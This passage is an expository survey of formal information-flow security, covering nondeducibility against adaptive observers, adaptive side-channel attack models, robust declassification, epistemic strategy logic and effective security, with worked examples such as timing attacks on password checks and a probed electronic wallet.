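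They therefore propose a *small message criterion* to use alongside capacity. A system fails it if a message of a given length can get through within a given time with at least a given accuracy. The designer can set stricter limits for more sensitive secrets.

Mestel's scheduler also has a long-run rate of zero, since $2 \log_2 n$ grows much more slowly than $n$. But an accomplice could send a four-digit PIN, which has only 10,000 possible values, through the scheduler in about 150 steps.

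## When the observer probes

The low user of the one-time-pad machine can only watch. Most real low users can also type, so a low user with no accomplice might try an input and use the result to choose the next. If a system satisfies nondeducibility on inputs or on strategies, no series of inputs chosen this way lets the user rule out anything that the definition protects.

### Why clever questions gain nothing

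A low view contains the low user's actions and what the low screen showed. Both definitions apply to every low view that can occur, including those of an observer who probes the system.

To prove this, let $\lambda$ be any low strategy, including one that chooses each question based on earlier answers. Suppose that a low user who follows $\lambda$ has the view $v$ after $n$ steps.

- If the machine satisfies nondeducibility on inputs, then for every sequence $\alpha$ of $n$ high actions, some run combines $\alpha$ with $v$. The low user's actions in that run are the ones in $v$, so the low user is following $\lambda$ there too. The low user therefore cannot rule out $\alpha$.
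- If the machine satisfies nondeducibility on strategies, then for every high strategy $\pi$, some run consistent with $\pi$ gives the low user the view $v$. The low user is again following $\lambda$ in that run, and so cannot rule out $\pi$.

In the second case, the low views that can occur when the two users follow $\lambda$ and $\pi$ are

$$V_L(\lambda, \pi) = \{v \in V_L : \text{the low actions in } v \text{ follow } \lambda\}.$$

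The right-hand side doesn't mention $\pi$, so changing the high strategy makes no difference to a low user who asks questions.

A checker can ignore low strategies that react to what the low user sees, as long as it tries every fixed list of low inputs. One low view that rules something out is enough to prove that a low user can learn something. We can copy the low actions from that view into a fixed list, and a low user who types the list without looking can end up with the same view. A high strategy that reacts to the screen, by contrast, can leak what no fixed list of inputs could. To leak, it must prevent some low view whatever random choices the machine makes, and it may need a different input for each choice.

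The result doesn't cover secrets that the definitions leave out, so a low user may still be able to guess a password that the system itself created. The definitions also don't account for probability, and an observer can improve the odds of guessing correctly by repeating a probe. Suppose the high user enters one bit, and each time the low user presses a button, the screen shows that bit with probability 0.9 and its opposite with probability 0.1. Either bit could produce any series of answers, so the system satisfies both definitions. But a low user who presses the button nine times and picks the more frequent answer will be wrong less than once in a thousand attempts.

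### Testing with an idle observer

The proof also fails if the analyst has considered only a low user who does nothing. For example, a machine might have the high user enter a bit $x$ at the first step. The low user can then wait, which makes the low screen show 0, or ask, which makes it show $x$.

| Low user's action | Screen if $x = 0$ | Screen if $x = 1$ |
|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 | 0 |
| Ask | 0 | 1 |

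If the low user stays idle during a test, the screen shows only 0s, which are compatible with any input from the high user. But a low user who asks and sees 1 knows that $x$ is not 0. The machine fails nondeducibility on inputs because the definition includes the views in which the low user asks.

Such a test misses nothing on Cassez and colleagues' version of the one-time-pad machine, where the low user has only one action. For most other systems, the analyst has to include every low action, and trying a sample may not be enough. If the machine shows $x$ only to a low user who has typed a particular 20-bit code, a tester who types 20 bits at random has about a one in a million chance of finding the leak. An unwinding proof would not miss it, because the third condition on an unwinding relation has to hold for every low action in every state the proof covers.

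### Systems that have to answer

Some systems, such as login screens, can't satisfy nondeducibility because they have to disclose something. In these systems, the low user's choice of questions can greatly affect how much that user learns.

Suppose a secret is a whole number from 1 to 1,024, and the system answers any question of the form "is the secret at least $t$?" A low user who adapts can begin with $t = 513$, which splits the possibilities in half, and then split whichever half remains. If the secret is 700, the search goes like this:

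| Question | Answer | Numbers still possible |
|---|---|---|
| At least 513? | Yes | 513 to 1,024 |
| At least 769? | No | 513 to 768 |
| At least 641? | Yes | 641 to 768 |
| At least 705? | No | 641 to 704 |
| At least 673? | Yes | 673 to 704 |
| At least 689? | Yes | 689 to 704 |
| At least 697? | Yes | 697 to 704 |
| At least 701? | No | 697 to 700 |
| At least 699? | Yes | 699 to 700 |
| At least 700? | Yes | 700 |

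Ten questions are always enough, because $2^{10} = 1{,}024$.

A low user who must write down all the questions in advance needs 1,023 of them to be sure of identifying the number. Only the question "at least 700?" gives different answers for 699 and 700, so a list without it can't distinguish those two numbers. Each of the 1,023 pairs of neighbouring numbers requires its own question in the same way.

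The gap grows quickly with the number of questions, even if the fixed list spaces its questions as evenly as possible:

| Questions asked | Most numbers still possible, adaptive | Most numbers still possible, fixed list |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 512 | 512 |
| 3 | 128 | 256 |
| 7 | 8 | 128 |
| 10 | 1 | 94 |

Mestel's method of counting the low user's possible views gives the same comparison in bits. Ten fixed questions can produce only 11 different sets of answers, or about 3.5 bits, while ten adaptive questions can produce 1,024, or 10 bits.

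For yes-or-no questions about a secret that stays the same, the gap can't be larger than this. A plan for ten adaptive questions has one first question, up to two second questions, up to four third questions and so on, for a total of at most 1,023. Someone with a fixed list could ask all of them and ignore the irrelevant answers.

In other cases there is no gap between adaptive and fixed questions. If the system reveals any binary digit of the secret on request, ten fixed questions are enough. If it answers only questions of the form "is the secret exactly $t$?", adapting hardly helps, because each "no" eliminates one number whatever the earlier answers were.

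### Köpf and Basin's model of adaptive attacks

A *side channel* carries information through a device's physical behaviour, such as the time it takes or the power it uses. Cassez and colleagues note that attackers have worked out cryptographic keys just from how long the operations took.

A side channel can make an otherwise harmless query reveal useful information. Suppose a login program compares a guess with an eight-letter password one letter at a time and stops at the first difference. There are about 209 billion such passwords, but a user who can time the program precisely learns how many letters at the start of the guess were right. This user can find the letters in order and finish in about 200 guesses.

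Köpf and Basin (2007), in *An Information-Theoretic Model for Adaptive Side-Channel Attacks*, give a general way to measure attacks like this. They model the system as a function $f$ that takes a fixed secret key $k$ and a message $m$ chosen by the attacker. The attacker observes $f(k, m)$, which might be a running time. Attackers know exactly how the system works and have unlimited computing power, so they can always work out which keys would have produced a given observation.

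Two keys are indistinguishable under $m$ if $f(k_1, m) = f(k_2, m)$. Each message therefore divides the keys into *blocks*, which are groups of keys that the attacker can't tell apart using that message alone. The attacker chooses how to divide the keys by choosing a message, and the system's response identifies the block that contains the real key.

An attack strategy is then a tree. Its root is the set of all keys. At each point the attacker chooses a message, and there is a branch for each possible response, leading to the keys that remain. Köpf and Basin give an example with four keys and three available ways of dividing them:

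$$\{1\}\,|\,\{2,3,4\} \qquad \{1,2\}\,|\,\{3,4\} \qquad \{1,2,3\}\,|\,\{4\}$$

These divisions correspond to asking whether the key is at least 2, at least 3 or at least 4. The attacker starts with the middle one. If the response is $\{1,2\}$, the attacker uses the first division next, and otherwise uses the last, so two steps identify the key in either case.

To measure progress, Köpf and Basin calculate the attacker's expected uncertainty after each step. One of their measures is Shannon's entropy. Another is *guessing entropy*, the average number of guesses of the form "is it this key?" that the attacker would still need. If $p_1$ is the probability of the likeliest key, $p_2$ that of the next, and so on, it equals

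$$G = 1 \cdot p_1 + 2 \cdot p_2 + 3 \cdot p_3 + \cdots$$

When the four keys are equally likely, the best strategy gives these results:

| Steps taken | Entropy in bits | Guessing entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 |

Starting with $\{1\}\,|\,\{2,3,4\}$ would be worse, because it would leave an average of about 1.19 bits of uncertainty and 1.75 guesses after one step. A third measure, *marginal guesswork*, is the number of guesses needed to reach a chosen probability of success, such as one half.

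Köpf and Basin define a system's resistance after $n$ steps as the uncertainty that remains after the attacker uses the best $n$-step strategy. They prove that resistance never rises as $n$ increases. A designer can use the curve of resistance against $n$ to decide, for example, how many attempts to permit before changing the key.

Averages can hide a few keys that are especially easy to find. Köpf and Basin therefore also define a worst-case version, based on the block whose keys take the fewest guesses.

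Finding the best strategy can take a lot of computation. In the game with 1,024 numbers, a three-question strategy has to specify seven possible questions, one for each point in the tree. With 1,023 useful questions available at each point, there are more than $10^{21}$ strategies. *An Information-Theoretic Model for Adaptive Side-Channel Attacks* includes both exact algorithms and approximation techniques, and uses them to study timing and power attacks on cryptographic hardware. In a later version, Köpf and Basin measure uncertainty against the number of interactions with a system rather than the number of side-channel measurements.

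### Robust declassification

Köpf and Basin's curve shows how much an attacker could learn, but not whether the designer meant to disclose it. The deliberate release of secret information is called *declassification*. In *Declassification*, Sabelfeld and Sands describe the main security concern as whether an attacker can compromise the release mechanism and extract more than intended.

In 2001, Zdancewic and Myers proposed one answer, *robust declassification*. It requires that an active attacker, who can influence the system, learn no more than a passive attacker, who only watches.

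Cassez and colleagues use "active attacker" to mean an attacker who has planted a Trojan horse on the high side. In the examples below, the active attacker is instead a low user who supplies data and has no help from anyone with access to the secret.

Write $o(a, s)$ for what the attacker observes when the secret is $s$ and the attacker behaves in the way $a$, and let $a_0$ stand for only watching. For a deterministic system, the requirement is that for every attack $a$ and all secrets $s$ and $s'$,

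$$\text{if } o(a_0, s) = o(a_0, s'), \text{ then } o(a, s) = o(a, s').$$

If an observer can't distinguish two secrets by watching the system, they must not be able to distinguish them by interfering with it either. To show that a system violates this requirement, we need four runs, one for each combination of two secrets and two ways the observer can behave.

Consider an electronic wallet that tells a shop whether it holds enough money for a purchase. The usual price is £100, but an attacker may be able to change it:

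| | Wallet holds £500 | Wallet holds £700 |
|---|---|---|
| Price stays at £100 | Accepted | Accepted |
| Attacker sets the price to £600 | Declined | Accepted |

The passive attacker can't tell the two wallets apart, but the active attacker can, so the system isn't robust. If nobody outside the shop could affect the price, the system would be robust. A sale would still disclose something about the customer's balance, but only what the designer had accepted.

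An attacker who sets the price repeatedly can find the exact balance, and may not need to choose each price based on earlier responses. Suppose the wallet holds a whole number of pounds below 1,024 and pays whenever it can. The attacker charges £512, £256, £128 and so on down to £1. A wallet that holds £700 pays the first charge and has £188 left, declines £256, then pays £128 and has £60 left. By the end, the accepted charges add up to £700. Ten fixed charges are enough because each payment changes the secret balance, so the wallet does the subtraction that an adaptive attacker would otherwise have to do.

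Robustness doesn't limit how much a system discloses. A system that displays every secret to everyone is robust, because an active attacker has nothing more to learn. An analyst therefore has to decide separately whether a passive attacker learns too much.

However, the requirement rules out ordinary login screens. If neither of two possible passwords is "apple", guessing "apple" produces the same response for both, but a different guess may match one of them. A login screen has to let the user's guess partly determine what the system discloses. To permit such systems, a designer needs to specify which kinds of influence are acceptable.

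Askarov and Myers address this with a framework based on how much an attacker can influence what they learn. They treat *endorsement*, a system's decision to trust an outside value, as a form of attacker control. They also found that earlier versions of robustness automatically accepted any program that never terminates, even if it released information improperly as it ran. Those versions therefore couldn't establish anything about servers, which are meant to run indefinitely and are among the easiest programs to probe.

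### A questioner with an accomplice

A low user who probes the system may also have an accomplice on the high side. If the accomplice can see what the low user types, the low user can send requests and the accomplice can answer them through a covert channel.

Requests can save the low user a lot of time. Suppose a Trojan horse can read about a million files of a million bits each and leaks one bit per round through a machine that runs 1,000 rounds per second. Sending every file would take more than 30 years, but the low user can identify any one file with a 20-bit request and receive it in about 17 minutes.

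The request doesn't increase how many bits can leak in a given time, but it lets the low user get the bits that matter and choose them after seeing the first few results.

Nondeducibility on strategies already covers this combination. A high strategy can depend on everything in the high view, including requests from the low user. The equation for $V_L(\lambda, \pi)$ holds for every pair of strategies, including pairs that the two users planned together. If the machine satisfies the definition, the low user can't rule out any high strategy, whatever the low user asks and however the accomplice replies.

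An idle-observer test can miss such a leak even if it considers every high strategy. Suppose we add a button to the one-time-pad machine, so that the low screen shows $x \oplus y$ in a given round only if the low user has pressed it. Otherwise the screen shows 0. The leak now requires both users to act:

| | High user follows a fixed list | High user reacts to the pad bit |
|---|---|---|
| Low user waits | No leak | No leak |
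| Low user presses the button | No leak | Secret appears |

An analyst would pass the machine after examining only the top row, where the low user is idle, or only the left column, where the high inputs are fixed lists.

### What the attacker is assumed to know

What an attacker can deduce depends on what the attacker already knows. The definitions in earlier sections assume that the low user understands the system's design. Huang and van der Meyden's epistemic strategy logic also lets us separately add knowledge of one's own strategy and knowledge of someone else's.

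The logic, in which each user's strategy is part of the system's state, writes $L$ for what the low user observes, $\sigma(L)$ for the low user's strategy and $\sigma(H)$ for the high user's. The formula $D_G\,\varphi$ means that someone could deduce the fact $\varphi$ from the items in the set $G$. More precisely, $\varphi$ is true at every moment, in every run, at which those items are the same as they are now. An analyst can then choose between several versions of what a low user knows:

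| Formula | What the low user takes into account |
|---|---|
| $D_{\{L\}}\,\varphi$ | The system's design and the low user's observations |
| $D_{\{L,\sigma(L)\}}\,\varphi$ | The same, and the low user's own strategy |
| $D_{\{L,\sigma(L),\sigma(H)\}}\,\varphi$ | The same, and the high user's strategy |

Each extra item can only reduce the number of situations the low user has to consider, so the low user can deduce at least as much in each row as in the row above.

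Whether the second row differs from the first depends on how much the user remembers. If the low view records every low action, knowing their own strategy tells the user nothing new, because every run that fits the view already follows that strategy. This is why the proof about lone observers was so short. But in the version of the logic that Huang and van der Meyden mainly study, users remember nothing and reason only from what they currently observe, so a user may see a number in a file without knowing who put it there.

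In the third row, it matters where the secret is stored. On the one-time-pad machine, we could describe an accomplice who wants to send a 1 as following the strategy "enter the opposite of the pad bit". A low user who knew this strategy would know the secret before the run began, so the machine would have leaked nothing. Knowledge of a strategy is useful as a concept only if the strategy is a general rule, such as "enter $x \oplus z$", and the secret $z$ is stored elsewhere in the state. Huang and van der Meyden's examples follow this pattern.

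#### A card number that should have gone

Huang and van der Meyden show why this matters with an online payment example. A customer gives a credit card number to a payment processor, which deals with the merchant and the bank. The merchant must never see the number. The processor should erase the number once the payment is complete, so that anyone who breaks in later can't find it.

An attacker then breaks in and copies part of the processor's memory into a file. The attacker can also write to the file directly, so they can draw conclusions from it only if they know their own strategy. Without that knowledge, a card number in the file might be one they put there themselves.

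Suppose the processor erases the card number by overwriting it with a random one. An attacker who finds a number in the processor's memory then can't tell whether it is the customer's.

But the processor has a flaw. It waits to overwrite the number until the merchant has acknowledged the payment. To avoid keeping the customer waiting, it reports that the payment is complete after a certain time even if the merchant hasn't replied. A merchant who is working with the attacker can simply not reply. The real number then stays in memory, and an attacker who knows the merchant's strategy knows that it is real:

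| What the attacker takes into account | What a number in the attacker's file could be |
|---|---|
| The file alone | The attacker's own entry, a random number or the real one |
| The attacker's strategy as well | A random number or the real one |
| The merchant's strategy as well | The real one |

The accomplices in earlier examples could all read the secret, but the merchant never sees the card number. The merchant also sends nothing to the attacker, yet the attacker still learns the number from that silence. An analyst who considered only accomplices with access to secrets would miss the attack.

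#### The cost of memory

The logic is easier to check when users have no memory. Huang and van der Meyden's formula for nondeducibility on strategies belongs to a part of the logic that a computer can check in polynomial space. On Cassez and colleagues' machines, where users remember everything, the corresponding problem can require exponential space.

However, an attacker without memory is unrealistically weak. Suppose a system displays an encrypted bit $x \oplus k$ and then the key $k$. A user who has forgotten the first value when the second appears learns nothing about $x$, but a user who remembers both can compute it. Huang and van der Meyden agree that an attacker's knowledge should include past observations, but no algorithm could check every formula of their logic if users had perfect memories.

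### Counting only the leaks that do harm

All these approaches measure what an attacker can find out, but not what the attacker could do with it. In *Information Security as Strategic (In)effectivity*, Jamroga and Tabatabaei (2016) argue that a leak is significant only if it improves the attacker's ability to do damage, since attackers usually want information in order to achieve something else, such as taking money from an account.

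Their example comes from telephone banking, where some banks check a caller's identity by asking for the caller's mother's maiden name. Suppose a customer mentions a relative's maiden name on her blog. A stranger could use the name to get into her account if the relative is her mother, but the name is probably harmless if the relative is her grandmother. The name alone doesn't show whether it is dangerous to reveal.

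Both blog posts violate noninterference, because anyone who reads the blog learns something the customer did. To distinguish them, Jamroga and Tabatabaei start with a goal for the system, such as "no stranger ever gets into the account". A system is *effectively secure* if the low users have no strategy that is certain to defeat the goal. In their model, the mother's maiden name is one of two possibilities, and a wrong answer ends the attempt. A stranger who reads the mother's name on the blog can always get in, but one who reads the grandmother's name still has to guess, so in that case the system remains effectively secure.

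A system can also be insecure for reasons that have nothing to do with leaks. If the bank let in every caller without asking any questions, hiding the customer's blog wouldn't help. Jamroga and Tabatabaei therefore compare the real system with an idealized version that behaves identically but shows the low users less. They construct it as follows:

1. They link any two states if high actions alone can lead from one to the other.
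2. If two states are linked, they also link the states that the same low action leads to from each of them. They continue until there are no more links to add, treating states as linked if a chain of links connects them.
3. They merge the low observations in linked states, so that the low users can no longer tell them apart.

The result satisfies noninterference, and they prove that no version with less merging does. In the banking example, reading the blog now looks the same whatever the customer has written. A system is *effectively information-secure* if its low users can defeat the goal only when they could also do so in the idealized version. The bank that lets everyone in passes this test because its problem isn't a leak, but the blog about the customer's mother fails it.

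Jamroga and Tabatabaei suggest that the same comparison could use nondeducibility instead of noninterference. They leave open which definitions have a single least-merged version to compare with.

One weakness of the proposal is that it counts only attacks that are certain to succeed. The stranger who reads about the grandmother has a 50 per cent chance of guessing the mother's name, which few banks would consider secure. If there were 10,000 possible names and the blog narrowed them down to two, there would still be no harm under the definition. This fits poorly with the idea that inspired the proposal, the *value of information* in decision theory, which depends on how much information raises someone's expected payoff. A version based on probabilities would count both leaks.

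A more basic objection is that an analyst has to know the attacker's goals in advance. Jamroga and Tabatabaei partly answer this by basing their definition on the system's goal and assuming only that the attacker wants to defeat it. For example, a bank can list what must never happen to its accounts without knowing why anyone might want it to happen.

But information can do harm outside the system that released it. The blog post about the grandmother becomes harmful once another company uses grandmothers' maiden names as a security question. The blog's owner couldn't have included that company's goals in the analysis, and can't take the name back once strangers have read it. Nondeducibility avoids this problem by protecting the chosen secret whatever anyone later does with it, but for the same reason it protects the grandmother's name as strictly as the mother's.
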